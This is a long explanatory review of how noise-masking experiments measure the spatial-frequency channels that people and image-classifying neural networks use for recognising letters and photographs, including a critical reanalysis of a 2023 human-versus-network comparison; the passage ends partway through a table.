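# Measuring the Spatial-Frequency Channels of Human Vision and Neural Networks

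## Spatial frequency, channels and how noise reveals them

Any picture is a sum of regular light-dark patterns, some coarse and some fine. Researchers study spatial-frequency channels to learn which of those patterns an observer uses to recognise a letter or an object, and whether people and neural networks use the same ones. The networks are image classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to sort pictures into categories. Solomon and Pelli (1994) traced human letter recognition to a single filter tuned to one band of frequencies in *The visual filter mediating letter identification*. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) found that the networks' band is two to four times as wide as the human one.

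That difference led to two claims. The first is that a network's band predicts how much the network relies on shape rather than texture, and how well it withstands tiny image changes designed to fool it. The second is that a network confined to the human band would withstand such changes better.

### Spatial frequency and its units

The simplest pattern is a grating, a set of parallel light and dark bars whose brightness varies smoothly as a sine wave. One light bar and one dark bar make a cycle. The grating's spatial frequency is the number of cycles per unit of distance. Its contrast is how far the brightness rises and falls from its average, as a fraction of that average, and ranges from 0 for a uniform grey to 1 when the dark bars reach black.

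By Fourier's theorem, any image equals a sum of gratings that differ in frequency, contrast, orientation and position. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the lowest frequencies carry the large light and dark areas, which show roughly where the dog ends and the grass begins. Higher frequencies add the legs, ears and muzzle, and the highest add single hairs, blades of grass and sharp edges. Blurring the photograph removes the high frequencies, so subtracting the blurred copy from the original leaves only them, visible as faint edges and fur on flat grey.

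The unit of distance varies between studies, which makes results easy to misread. Vision scientists often count cycles per degree of visual angle, which describes the pattern on the retina. (A degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length.) Others count cycles per object, such as cycles per letter. Multiplying cycles per degree by the object's size in degrees gives cycles per object. Young and Smithson (2014), in *Critical band masking reveals the effects of optical distortions on the channel*, used letters one degree in size, so 3 cycles per letter is also 3 cycles per degree. If the reader steps back until the letter spans a quarter of a degree, the same pattern still has 3 cycles per letter but 12 cycles per degree.

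A network has no viewing distance, so comparisons with networks usually measure spatial frequency in cycles per image, counted across the full width of the picture. This unit does not depend on the size of the object in the picture. If a dog fills half the width, 28 cycles per image is 14 cycles per dog.

Researchers compare spatial frequencies by their ratio, measured in octaves. An octave is a doubling, and the number of octaves between two frequencies is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio, so 14 to 28 cycles per image is one octave and 14 to 56 is two. A small difference in octaves can be a large difference in cycles per image. For example, a band centred on 28 cycles per image runs from about 20 to 40 if it is one octave wide, and from 7 to 112 if it is four octaves wide.

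The limit is also 112 cycles in many of the images that networks receive, because they are 224 pixels wide and each cycle needs at least two pixels, one light and one dark. When a camera or program samples a finer grating too sparsely, the grating appears as a false, coarser one. For example, 150 cycles sampled at 224 points are indistinguishable from 74.

### Filters in the ear and in the eye

The method for finding an observer's band came from the study of hearing. Harvey Fletcher, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, reported the classic experiment in 1940. A listener tries to hear a pure tone against a band of noise centred on the tone's frequency. The experimenter widens the band while keeping the noise equally strong at each frequency within it. At first the tone has to become louder to stay audible. Beyond a certain width, called the critical band, further widening makes no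 difference because the added noise does not reach whatever detects the tone. *Fletcher and the power spectrum model of hearing* (Carlyon, 1995) reports that only the noise components close to the tone's frequency determine the masking.

This experiment is poorly documented. Allen (1996), in *Harvey Fletcher's role in the creation of communication acoustics*, traces the idea to a 1933 paper on loudness by Fletcher and Wilden Munson, and describes the much-cited 1940 article as a tutorial that began as a dinner address to physics teachers. The article gave the band-widening result without the methods. Later researchers measured the ear's filters in other ways, so the idea does not depend on that article. In the model they adopted, which Moore describes in *Psychoacoustics*, the ear behaves like a bank of overlapping filters, each of which passes a limited range of frequencies. The listener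 uses the filter centred near the tone and detects the tone when the ratio of tone to noise at that filter's output reaches a fixed value. At 1,000 hertz the filter is about 132 hertz wide, or a fifth of an octave.

Campbell and Robson (1968) made the corresponding argument for vision in *Application of Fourier analysis to the visibility of gratings*. Serving as their own two subjects, they viewed gratings on a cathode-ray tube and adjusted the contrast until the bars were barely visible. Their test pattern was a square-wave grating, which has hard-edged bars. It is the sum of a sine wave at the same frequency, called the fundamental, and weaker sine waves at three times that frequency, five times, and so on. The fundamental's amplitude is 4/π, or 1.273, times that of a plain sine-wave grating of equal contrast. If only the fundamental mattered for detection, people should be 1.273 times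 as sensitive to the square wave as to the sine wave. For one subject, the measured ratio, pooled over frequencies from 1 to 35 cycles per degree, was 1.280, with a standard error of 0.025. The prediction failed only for very coarse gratings, below about 0.8 cycles per degree.

A second test gave stronger evidence. At threshold, the hard-edged bars looked soft, exactly like a sine wave. As Campbell and Robson raised the contrast, they could tell the two apart once the component at three times the bars' frequency reached the contrast at which it would have been visible by itself. A saw-tooth grating, whose first additional component is at twice the grating's frequency, gave the same result to within a few per cent.

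A single detector that pooled all frequencies should have responded to the extra components sooner, and Campbell and Robson's calculations for one such detector did not fit their data. They proposed many detectors working in parallel, each behind its own filter, and called each filter with its detector a channel. They could not determine how narrow the filters were. Their evidence suggested that a channel is much less sensitive at a third of its best frequency and at three times it, a span of more than three octaves. The paper's closing description of mechanisms that respond "hardly at all" at frequencies a factor of two from their best goes beyond this evidence.

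In the study of recognition, "channel" has come to mean the band of frequencies an observer relies on for a task. Solomon and Pelli argued that for letters, this band is one of the filters people use to see gratings. In a network, "channel" describes behaviour and need not correspond to any component.

### Critical-band masking

To find the channel for recognition, researchers turn Fletcher's procedure into a scan across frequencies:

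1. Choose a task with definite answers, such as naming letters or sorting photographs into 16 categories.
2. Add random noise to the pictures, filtered so that it occupies one band of frequencies, often an octave wide.
3. Find the threshold for that band. Either hold the picture fixed and strengthen the noise until accuracy falls to a criterion such as 50%, or hold the noise fixed and raise the contrast of the picture until accuracy climbs to the criterion.
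4. Repeat for the other bands, and plot the harm done by noise against its frequency.

Subramanian and colleagues strengthened the noise, whereas Young and Smithson raised the contrast of the letters. Young and Smithson used noise at eight centre frequencies from 1 to 14 cycles per degree and measured how much each noise band raised the threshold above its level without noise. With either method, noise severely impairs recognition when it is inside the channel and has little effect when it is far from it.

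A short calculation shows why such a plot should trace the filter. Suppose that the observer passes the picture through a linear filter and then decides, and that the decision succeeds at the criterion rate when the signal energy *E* is a fixed multiple *k* of the noise that gets through. Some of that noise, *M*, arises inside the observer. The rest is the added noise, of power *N*, multiplied by the filter's gain *G* in the band under test. At threshold, then,

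*E* = *k*(*M* + *NG*).

Without added noise the threshold is *kM*, so the noise raises it by *kNG*, in proportion to the gain. If the experimenter varies the noise instead, the noise power the observer can tolerate is (*E*/*k* − *M*)/*G*, which is inversely proportional to the gain. Repeating the measurement band by band therefore recovers the shape of *G*.

Three numbers summarise the curve. The centre frequency is where noise does most harm. The peak noise sensitivity expresses how little noise is enough to spoil recognition at that frequency. The bandwidth is the curve's width in octaves, commonly measured between the two points at half the maximum height. This width depends on the vertical scale. A bell-shaped filter is 1.4 times as wide when the axis shows sensitivity to the noise's standard deviation as when it shows sensitivity to its power, because power is the square of the standard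 deviation. Published widths for people vary. Subramanian and colleagues measured 1.0 octave for photographs, while Chung, Legge and Tjan (2002), in *Spatial frequency characteristics of letter identification in central and peripheral vision*, put Solomon and Pelli's letter channel at about 2 octaves. Yancy, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Size-dependence of object recognition in natural scenes*, give 1.5 octaves for the human filter.

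The calculation assumes a linear filter followed by a simple decision. For people, the linear filter is a fair approximation under steady lighting and near threshold, the conditions in which Campbell and Robson tested it. The simple decision is a less reliable assumption, because an observer with many filters may switch to whichever one the noise affects least. Moore reports that listeners do this, and that the measured curve then has a sharper tip than any single filter would produce. A careless experiment could therefore make a broad channel look narrow.

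Networks are strongly non-linear, and noise of a kind absent from their training may disrupt later stages of processing even if the network was using nothing in that frequency band. Masking shows directly which noise frequencies impair performance, but the inference that the network relies on those frequencies is less secure than it is for people.

### Filtering the image instead

Instead of adding noise, an experimenter can filter out some of the picture's spatial frequencies and check whether the observer can still name what remains. A low-pass filter keeps only the frequencies below a cutoff, a high-pass filter only those above it, and a band-pass filter only those between two limits.

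Filtering measures which frequencies suffice for recognition, whereas masking measures where interference spoils it, and the results can differ widely. For example, a bicycle may be recognisable from its coarse outline alone and also from its fine edges alone. Filtering would show that either band suffices, but not which one the observer uses when both are present. A flexible observer may also switch to another band when filtering removes the preferred one. Masking keeps the whole image but adds noise to it. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods yield different results in people, so a filtering study and a masking study of the same observer can differ without either being wrong.

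### Shape bias and adversarial attacks

Shape bias is the first of the two behaviours that the channel might explain. Robert Geirhos and colleagues measured it with cue-conflict images, in which the outline comes from one category and the surface from another. For a cat with the skin of an elephant, "cat" counts as a shape answer and "elephant" as a texture answer. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either category. If 1,000 such images produce 200 shape answers, 600 texture answers and 200 that match neither, the shape bias is 200/800, or 0.25. Subramanian and colleagues describe the score as a share of all the images, which would make it 0.20. People score close to 1.

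The second is robustness to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image, often invisible to people, designed to make a network misclassify it. A common way to compute one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, increases the network's error at each step. The attacker first limits either the largest change to any single pixel (the L-infinity norm) or the square root of the summed squares of all the changes (the L2 norm). A program then uses the network's weights to calculate which way to alter each pixel to increase the error, and takes a small step in that direction. If the change now exceeds the limit, the program cuts it back to the limit, which is the projection, and then takes the next step. White-box accuracy is the network's accuracy on images that an attacker with access to the weights has altered in this way.

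Adversarial training perturbs images to cause errors in the current network and adjusts the weights so that the network still labels them correctly. A larger limit on the perturbation makes the training stronger.

A mismatch between human and network channels could matter for both adversarial vulnerability and texture bias. Noise at frequencies inside the network's channel but outside the human one would mislead the network without affecting people, and an adversarial perturbation might do the same. Subramanian and colleagues point to earlier findings that adversarial perturbations hold most of their power at high frequencies, and that people use higher frequencies to tell textures apart than to recognise objects. On that view, a channel that extends to overly high frequencies would expose a network to attacks people can't see and also give it more texture information.

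The argument doesn't show that narrowing the network's channel would make an attack visible to people, though. A white-box attacker works from the network's weights and can aim at whatever frequencies the network uses, so a narrower channel would push the perturbation into the band that people use too. Whether people would notice it there depends on how strong a perturbation the network can withstand inside its channel, which the width of the channel does not determine.

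## Letters: the first measurement of a recognition channel

The human channel in these arguments was first measured in experiments with letters. Detecting a grating only requires telling a pattern from a blank, but naming a letter requires choosing among many learned categories, so reading might not use the filters that detect gratings. Solomon and Pelli tested whether it does.

### From thresholds to a filter

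Solomon and Pelli used low-pass and high-pass noise instead of moving one narrow band of noise across the spectrum. They varied the cutoff and, at each setting, measured how strong the letter had to be for people to name it.

Suppose the channel passes only 1.5 to 6 cycles per letter. Low-pass noise with a cutoff of 1 cycle per letter hardly affects the threshold, because the channel blocks it. As the cutoff moves from 1.5 to 6, more noise enters the channel and the threshold rises. Above 6 the threshold levels off, as it did for Fletcher's listeners. With high-pass noise, the threshold starts high and falls as the cutoff moves through the same range.

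The steepness of the climb gives the filter's gain. Let *N* now stand for the noise power per unit area of the two-dimensional frequency plane, and *G*(*f*) for the gain at frequency *f*. The noise in a thin ring of frequencies grows with the ring's circumference, 2π*f*. With low-pass noise up to a cutoff *c*, the letter's threshold energy is therefore

*E*(*c*) = *k*[*M* + *N* ∫₀ᶜ 2π*f* *G*(*f*) d*f*],

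where *M* is again the observer's internal noise and *k* the ratio of signal to noise that the task requires. Differentiating gives

d*E*/d*c* = 2π*kNc* *G*(*c*),

so the gain at any frequency is proportional to the slope of the threshold curve there, divided by the frequency. High-pass noise gives the same expression with a minus sign. An observer with one fixed filter should therefore yield the same curve from both kinds of noise. At any shared cutoff, the two rises in threshold should also add up to the rise that noise at all frequencies causes.

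Solomon and Pelli found that people identify letters through a band-pass filter centred on about 3 cycles per letter. *Discriminability Measures for Predicting Readability* gives its range as 1.5 to 6 cycles per letter, or two octaves, while Young and Smithson give its width as one to two octaves. The filter was identical to the one Solomon and Pelli found for detecting gratings. They concluded that people recognize letters of any given size through a single visual filter, which also limits how well they can recognize them.

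### Why a narrow filter was surprising

A letter has sharp edges, so its energy extends from less than one cycle per letter to the finest detail the eye can resolve. Much of that range helps tell letters apart. Chung and colleagues calculated how well an ideal observer, a program that makes the best possible use of the stimulus, could identify the 26 lower-case letters from one band of frequencies at a time. Its sensitivity peaked at 2.1 cycles per letter, but the curve was about 4 octaves wide at half its height.

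People can also read from frequencies outside the channel when no others are available. Kwon and Legge (2013), in *Higher-contrast requirements for recognizing low-pass–filtered letters*, report that letters remain legible after a low-pass filter with a cutoff of 0.9 cycles per letter, which is below the lower edge of Solomon and Pelli's filter. Parish and Sperling (1991) found that efficiency, the energy an ideal observer needs divided by the energy a person needs, had a clear peak of 0.42 at about 1.5 cycles per letter height. Oruc and Landy cite that study in *Letter identification*, a talk on the letter channel, but they overstate the evenness when they summarise earlier work as showing that people use the information in every band about equally well. Still, none of these results would suggest that noise outside a two-octave band does almost no harm.

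Solomon and Pelli's ideal observer had no lower limit to its band, and low-frequency noise impaired its performance most. Similarly, Young and Smithson found that a program that compares letters with stored templates had the most trouble telling letters apart when they deleted the low frequencies. These results suggest that people ignore the lowest frequencies because of some limit in their vision, not because those frequencies are useless. Chung and colleagues' calculation supports this less clearly, because their ideal observer lost sensitivity below 2 cycles per letter when it received one octave-wide band at a time.

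### Larger letters and the two-thirds power

*Letter identification is not scale invariant!* (1997), a conference abstract, showed that people do not recognise a letter in the same way at every size. If they did, the channel would stay at the same number of cycles per letter, as Parish and Sperling had reported and as Solomon and Pelli had claimed for letters from 0.5 to 15.8 degrees. The abstract reported masking experiments with three Latin fonts, one of them the ornate Künstler script, and with Chinese characters, at sizes from 0.07 to 10 degrees. The channel moved with size, but by less than expected.

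Majaj, Pelli and colleagues (2002) reported the work in full in *The role of spatial frequency channels in letter identification*. For each alphabet, font and size, they found a single channel, 1.6 ± 0.7 octaves wide. That spread is large, since the highest frequency in the band is less than twice the lowest at 0.9 octaves but almost five times the lowest at 2.3 octaves.

Its centre depended on the letters' stroke frequency, which is the number of lines that a horizontal slice through a letter crosses, divided by the letter's width and averaged over the alphabet. An ornate or complicated character has a higher stroke frequency than a plain one of the same size. With the channel's centre frequency *F* in cycles per degree and the stroke frequency *s* in strokes per degree, the relation is

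*F*/10 = (*s*/10)^(2/3).

Young and Smithson's letters, one degree in size and set in the typewriter font Courier, had 1.57 strokes per degree. The formula gives a channel frequency of 2.9 cycles per degree, or 2.9 cycles per letter. Making the letter eight times larger divides the stroke frequency by 8 but the channel frequency by only 4, because 8^(2/3) = 4. The channel is then at 0.73 cycles per degree, which across a letter 8 degrees wide is 5.8 cycles per letter, twice the value for the smaller letter. The reader therefore relies more on the edges of the strokes and less on the letter's overall shape.

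The same rule covers a much larger range. In figures that Kwon and Legge quote from Majaj and colleagues, the channel rises from 1.7 cycles per letter at 0.16 degrees to 7.7 at 16 degrees. Letter size increases 100-fold and cycles per letter 4.5-fold, close to the cube root of 100 (4.6). Yancy and colleagues found the same two-thirds power for photographs. A human channel expressed in cycles per letter or per image therefore holds only for the size at which people saw the letter or image.

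Complexity affects which spatial frequencies are sufficient to recognise a character, as well as the results of masking. Wang (2018), in *Comparing the minimum spatial frequency content for recognizing Chinese and alphabet characters*, measured the lowest cutoff that still leaves a character recognisable. This cutoff rose from 1.01 cycles per character for the simplest group to 2.00 for the most complex Chinese characters.

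Faces seem to need finer detail than letters, relative to their size. Parish and Sperling describe early demonstrations in which Ginsburg judged by eye that letters became clearly recognisable with a cutoff of 1 to 2 cycles per letter width, and that faces were best recognised in a band centred on 4 cycles per face width. Later band-pass experiments agree that people can identify letters from coarse bands in which faces are unrecognisable. The channel for faces may also depend less on size than the channel for letters. In *Critical frequencies in the perception of letters, faces, and novel shapes*, Oruç and Barton (2010) reported limited scale invariance for faces, meaning that, within limits, the channel keeps the same number of cycles per face as the face grows.

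### Looking through a cleaner band

All these measurements assume that the observer uses the same filter as the noise changes, rather than switching to a less noisy one as listeners do with tones. In vision, such switching is called off-frequency looking. It would make the measured filter's frequency too high with low-pass noise and too low with high-pass noise. The threshold increases from these two types of noise would also add up to less than the increase from noise at all frequencies.

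Majaj and colleagues found no such shift. Their observers kept using the same channel even when switching would have avoided the noise. Young and Smithson describe them as concluding that the letter determines the channel and the observer cannot choose it.

Oruc and Landy disputed this. Their observers saw a letter for 150 milliseconds and chose among five possibilities, with masking noise at four strengths. When the noise was strong enough, the observers did switch to another band. Oruc and Landy concluded that the noise in the earlier experiments had been too weak to make switching worthwhile.

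An invented example shows why the strength of the added noise matters. Suppose a letter is equally strong in two bands, and the observer's internal noise is 1 unit in band A and 4 in band B, where the eye is less sensitive. If the experimenter adds 2 units of noise to band A, its total is 3, and A is still the better choice. If the experimenter adds 10, the total is 11, and the observer should switch to B. An observer who always uses the less noisy band will therefore appear to be fixed to band A when the added noise is weak. On this account, the letter channel is the band people prefer in weak noise, but they can switch to another when the noise is strong.

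### Whether noise changes what it measures

Researchers add noise to learn about vision without noise. This approach assumes that people do the task the same way in both conditions. In their introduction to a collection of papers on the subject, Allard, Faubert and Pelli report suggestions that noise may change the tuning of the filters, or may even engage different mechanisms.

Hall, Wang and colleagues (2014) tested the assumption directly in *Effect of luminance noise on the object frequencies mediating letter identification*. Three of the authors named ten capital letters at four sizes. In one condition, low-pass or high-pass filters removed part of each letter, and the letters appeared without noise. In another, the same filtered letters appeared in white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies. In the third, as in Solomon and Pelli's experiment, the letters were whole and the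 noise was low-pass or high-pass. Hall and colleagues took the centre of the channel to be the cutoff at which the low-pass and high-pass threshold curves crossed. The table gives these centres in cycles per letter, with letter sizes converted to degrees.

| Letter size | Filtered letters, no noise | Filtered letters, white noise | Whole letters, filtered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66° | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
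| 1.3° | 2.6 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 2.6° | 3.7 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| 5.3° | 6.0 | 10.5 | 6.2 |
| Mean width, octaves | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

White noise nearly doubled the centre frequency for the largest letters. Hall and colleagues think this is most likely because the noise consisted of square patches that grew with the letter, and the large patches may have masked the letter's low frequencies especially strongly.

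Masking with filtered noise gave better results. At every letter size, it placed the channel's centre higher than measurements without noise did, but never by more than about a third of an octave. The estimates of width differed almost threefold. Hall and colleagues suggest that off-frequency looking may have broadened the estimate in filtered noise. Hearing studies that masked tones with narrow bands of noise suggest the opposite bias, so a correction for one method may not suit another. The position of the letter channel is therefore much better established than its width.

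These data also test the two-thirds power. The largest letters were eight times the size of the smallest, and in filtered noise the channel frequency rose by a factor of 2.7 in cycles per letter, where the formula predicts 2. With only three observers and four sizes, this is weak evidence against the exact exponent, but it clearly contradicts the older claim that the channel stays constant.

### A channel without a narrow filter

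Chung and colleagues proposed that the letter channel may not need a narrow filter. Three people named lower-case letters filtered to a band one octave wide, with no added noise. Sensitivity in central vision peaked at 2.0 cycles per letter on average, and the curve was 2.4 octaves wide in terms of contrast. In terms of power, the scale for a gain derived from threshold energies, the width would be about 1.7 octaves, close to Majaj and colleagues' 1.6.

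Chung and colleagues then gave an ideal observer the same letters, passed through a filter that copied one person's contrast sensitivity function, the curve of how well a person sees gratings of each frequency. This person's curve peaked at about 2.9 cycles per degree. They added white noise after the filter, and the ideal observer chose the letter that best matched the resulting image. The ideal observer had no narrow channels and could not select frequencies, but its sensitivity still formed a curve 2.25 octaves wide in central vision. They called this result a "phantom" channel.

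The program's sensitivity at each frequency is the eye's sensitivity multiplied by the information that distinguishes the letters. Both curves are broad, but their product is large only where both are large, so it is narrower than either. When the letter grows, its information moves to lower frequencies on the retina but the eye's curve does not move, so the peak of the product moves only part of the way.

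Chung and colleagues worked out how far by approximating each side of each curve as half a parabola on logarithmic axes. For small letters, the peak frequency *F* is a weighted average of two others:

log *F* = [*b*²/(*a*² + *b*²)] log *L* + [*a*²/(*a*² + *b*²)] log *S*.

Here *L* is the frequency, in cycles per degree, at which the letters differ most, and *S* is the frequency the eye sees best. The half-widths are *a* for the low-frequency side of the letter curve and *b* for the high-frequency side of the eye's curve. Because *L* is inversely proportional to letter size, the weight on log *L* is the exponent that relates channel frequency to stroke frequency. The measured half-widths were 1.26 and 1.28 octaves, so the exponent is about 0.5. For large letters, where the opposite sides of the curves matter, it is 0.56. The human exponents were 0.56 to 0.63. People's peak in central vision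 was 27 per cent higher than the program's, and Chung and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Under this proposal, the channel still describes behaviour, because people still rely on a limited band of spatial frequencies. Explaining that behaviour no longer requires a narrow filter that the brain selects for reading. The proposal also weakens Solomon and Pelli's argument from the match between letters and gratings, because a curve of the right width can arise without a shared narrow filter.

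Oruc and Landy tested whether the eye's uneven sensitivity makes the channel depend on letter size. If it does, evening out the sensitivity should remove that dependence, so they added white noise strong enough to outweigh the differences in sensitivity. The ideal observer then behaved the same way at all sizes, as predicted, but people's channels still shifted with size, even though this should have made them worse at the task. Oruc and Landy suggest that people have adapted over the long term to the sensitivity of their eyes and keep the habit when conditions change. Their experiments don't show how such a habit would form, but they rule out the simplest version of the proposal, in which people weigh the available information afresh on each trial.

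Hall and colleagues also objected that, because sensitivity to letters stops changing with size above about 1.3 degrees, the model predicts a constant number of cycles per letter for large letters, contrary to their data. This objection is weaker than it looks. That prediction would require an exponent of 1, but Chung and colleagues' formula gives large letters an exponent of 0.56, because sensitivity to gratings continues to fall at low frequencies.

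### Blurred letters

An out-of-focus eye mostly weakens the high spatial frequencies in an image, but it can also reverse light and dark at some of them, which adds false contours called spurious resolution. Young and Smithson used blurred letters to test whether the channel stays at the same spatial frequency when the image loses detail.

They computed the blur in advance and showed the letters through a small aperture, so that the optical faults of the three observers' eyes hardly mattered. The blur was defocus of about 2.7 dioptres, coma, or secondary astigmatism; ordinary glasses don't easily correct the last two. The channel for sharp letters was centred on 3.6 cycles per letter, somewhat above the 2.9 that the two-thirds power predicts. The centre fell to 2.3 with defocus, 2.7 with coma and 2.3 with secondary astigmatism.

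Blur could shift the masking curve to lower frequencies even if the observer kept the same channel, because less of the letter gets through at the channel's upper end. Young and Smithson therefore calculated how much each kind of blur reduced image quality within the channel for sharp letters, leaving out the frequencies that the noise masked. If observers had kept that channel, this loss should have predicted how much blur raised the threshold in each noise band, but it did not. The calculation fitted best when the channel moved to lower frequencies. A second version, which also penalised reversals of light and dark, gave inconsistent results across observers, so the conclusion depends on the measure of image quality.

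This fits Majaj and colleagues' view that the letter determines the channel, since blurring changes the letter. They had found that the channel moves when a filter leaves only one band of the letter, though less than in proportion to the filter's frequency. But another of Young and Smithson's results does not fit easily with a single narrow channel. They added a half-octave band of noise centred on 11 cycles per letter, far above the channel, to cover some of the false contours. The noise consistently raised thresholds for blurred letters, but for sharp letters it made little difference to two of the three observers. Channels seem to interact to some extent when the letter is degraded.

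Young and Smithson also tested for off-frequency looking, using noise with a gap around the channel, but they could not make the noise strong enough to get a clear answer. Their observers had no chance to get used to the blur, so people who have lived with such blur for years may use a different band.

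## Photographs of objects: 14 people and 76 networks compared

The letters in an alphabet are made of similar strokes, so a narrow band of frequencies may contain most of the information needed to tell them apart. Photographs contain objects of many sizes, with fur, wheels, shadows and cluttered backgrounds, so Subramanian and colleagues expected people to use a wider band for them. They tested this by masking photographs with noise, then gave the same pictures to 76 neural networks.

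### The pictures and the noise

The photographs came from ImageNet, a public collection for training and testing image classifiers. Its standard version has 1,000 categories, too many for a volunteer to memorise. Subramanian and colleagues therefore used a version with 16 broader categories: five animals (cat, dog, bird, elephant and bear), five vehicles (car, truck, boat, bicycle and airplane) and six everyday objects (chair, bottle, knife, clock, oven and keyboard). They drew 1,100 photographs at random, with roughly equal numbers from each category, and cropped them to 224 by 224 pixels.

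The researchers removed the colour from the photographs, because it is unclear what noise in one frequency band should mean for a colour picture. They also cut the contrast to 20 per cent of the original to leave room for the noise. No pixel can be darker than black or lighter than white, so strong noise on a full-contrast picture would be clipped at both limits, and the clipping would add frequencies outside the intended band.

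The noise occupied one of seven bands, each an octave wide, centred on 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. Its standard deviation was 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16. The band makes no difference when the standard deviation is 0, so there were 29 distinct conditions. A program chose the band and the standard deviation at random for each picture, so about 31 pictures fell into each noisy condition and about 220 had no noise.

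The paper gives the centre of the top band as 112 in one place and 128 in another, and one caption mentions 1,200 pictures instead of 1,100. Ecosyste.ms' *Code for Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, a copy of the notes that accompany the experiment's software, confirms the figure of 1,100. Of these, 50 served only to train the human volunteers. The test used the other 1,050, or about 30 per noisy condition.

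An octave-wide top band centred on 112 cycles per image would run from 79 to 158, but in a picture of this size only diagonal patterns can exceed 112, and none can exceed 158. The paper's supplement places this noise between 112 and 224 cycles per image, and the picture cannot contain most of that range. The frequency labels may therefore be too high by about half an octave. This makes the absolute frequencies less certain, but such an error would not affect the comparison between people and networks because it would apply to both.

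### How people and networks took the test

The 14 volunteers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and worked on their own screens for about an hour. On each trial they clicked a cross to bring up a picture with 16 category buttons below it, and the picture stayed until they chose one. They completed 50 practice trials with feedback, then 1,050 trials without feedback. Subramanian and colleagues discarded the data of anyone who scored below 50 per cent on pictures without noise.

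Volunteers viewed the pictures at uncontrolled sizes and distances, so the results exist only in cycles per image. This matters most for the finest noise. If a picture spanned 3 degrees of a volunteer's vision, 112 cycles per image would be 37 cycles per degree, far above the frequencies that the eye sees best. Noise that fine may have had little effect on people because they could hardly see it, whatever frequencies they use for recognition. People also had an advantage over the networks because they had unlimited time to look around the picture before answering.

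The networks were ready-made classifiers, which Subramanian and colleagues did not retrain for the task. Most were convolutional networks, which build their answer from small patches of the picture, and some were vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of the picture from the start. Subramanian and colleagues rescaled the pixel values to match the average and spread of the networks' training pictures. Without that step, only 20 of the 76 networks reached 50 per cent correct, even on pictures without noise.

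Each network gives a probability for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. To turn these into one of 16 answers, Subramanian and colleagues averaged the probabilities of all the fine categories within each coarse one and took the highest average. This rule favours coarse categories with few members, a bias that didn't affect people because they chose directly among the 16 buttons. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.6 to one of 100 dog breeds and 0.04 to one of five kinds of cat. The averages are 0.006 for dog and 0.008 for cat, so the answer counts as "cat".

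### From accuracy to a channel

Subramanian and colleagues found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50 per cent in each band and converted it to a level. A threshold of 0.02 became level 4, 0.04 level 3, 0.08 level 2 and 0.16 level 1. If accuracy stayed above 50 per cent even in the strongest noise, the band received level 0. A higher level therefore means that weaker noise was enough to reduce accuracy to 50 per cent.

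Every observer, human or network, was now a row of seven whole numbers. With the bands numbered from *x* = 0 at 1.75 cycles per image to *x* = 6 at 112, Subramanian and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped Gaussian curve to these numbers:

*f*(*x*) = *A* e^(−(*x* − *μ*)²/(2*σ*²)).

The curve has height *A*, centre *μ* and spread *σ*, from which the three properties of the channel follow:

- bandwidth = 2*σ*√(ln 4) octaves
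- centre frequency = 1.75 × 2^*μ* cycles per image
- peak noise sensitivity = 2^(*A* − 4).

The first formula holds because a Gaussian falls to half its height *σ*√(ln 4) on either side of its centre, and one step in *x* is one octave. The second turns a band number back into a frequency. The third equals 1 when the threshold at the peak is 0.02, and halves whenever that threshold doubles.

The fit to the average accuracy of the 14 people gave *σ* = 0.42 and *μ* = 4.50. The bandwidth is therefore 2 × 0.42 × 1.177 = 0.99 octaves, which the paper reports as 1.00, and the centre is 1.75 × 2^4.5 = 39.6 cycles per image. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers, had *σ* = 1.69 and *μ* = 4.49. Its channel is 4.0 octaves wide and centred on 39.3 cycles per image, almost the same centre as the human channel.

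### Wider on both sides

At half height, the human curve runs from 28 to 56 cycles per image and ResNet-50's from 10 to 156. The figure of 156 is an extrapolation, since the pictures cannot hold vertical or horizontal bars that fine. The only measured evidence that the network uses finer detail than people do comes from the noise band labelled 112.

The supplement to the paper lists the fitted curves of 74 networks. All 74 networks have bands that extend both above and below the human band. The narrowest runs from about 15 to 71 cycles per image. It belongs to an EfficientNet trained by the Noisy Student method, in which one network labels extra photographs for the next to learn from. Only 10 networks have a band centred above the human centre of 39.6 cycles per image. The networks' centres range from 24 to 56, with a median of 33.

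The networks use both finer and coarser detail than people. A network with the median centre and the median width would extend 1.3 octaves above the human band and 1.9 octaves below it. High-frequency adversarial perturbations would exploit only the part above the human band. The larger part, below it, is coarse structure that people apparently don't use, although they could.

Subramanian and colleagues concluded that people recognise photographs with the same one-octave channel that they use for letters and gratings, and called it "a canonical feature of human object recognition". They based the comparison on the channels' widths. The letter channel is at about 3 cycles per letter, while the photograph channel, at 39.6 cycles per image, is at about 20 cycles per object if the object fills half the picture. Because the letter channel also moves with the size of the letter on the retina, comparing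 positions properly would require the viewing distance, which an online experiment doesn't supply. Even the widths match only loosely, since Majaj and colleagues put the letter channel's width at 1.6 octaves.

### How little the human octave rests on

The published human curve peaks at a height of 4.00, halfway between the measured bands at 28 and 56 cycles per image. Its level is almost exactly 2 at those two bands and almost exactly 0 at the other five measured bands. Since the curve was fitted to whole-number levels, those levels were very probably 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0.

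These levels are reconstructed from the fitted curve, since the paper does not print them. Its colour map of human accuracies has no numbers, so it cannot confirm each level exactly. In the paper's demonstration of the method, the boundary between recognisable and unrecognisable pictures typically peaks at 28 to 56 cycles per image, which agrees with the reconstruction. The raw human data are public, so anyone can compute the levels from them.

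If the reconstruction is right, the human bandwidth depends on two equal numbers with zeros on either side, and many curves pass through these points. A Gaussian with a height of 3 and *σ* = 0.56 fits almost as well as the published one and is 1.3 octaves wide. The table shows both, along with ResNet-50's published curve.

| Noise band (cycles per image) | Human level, reconstructed | Published human curve, 1.0 octave | Alternative human curve, 1.3 octaves | Published ResNet-50 curve, 4.0 octaves |
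|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.1 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.4 |
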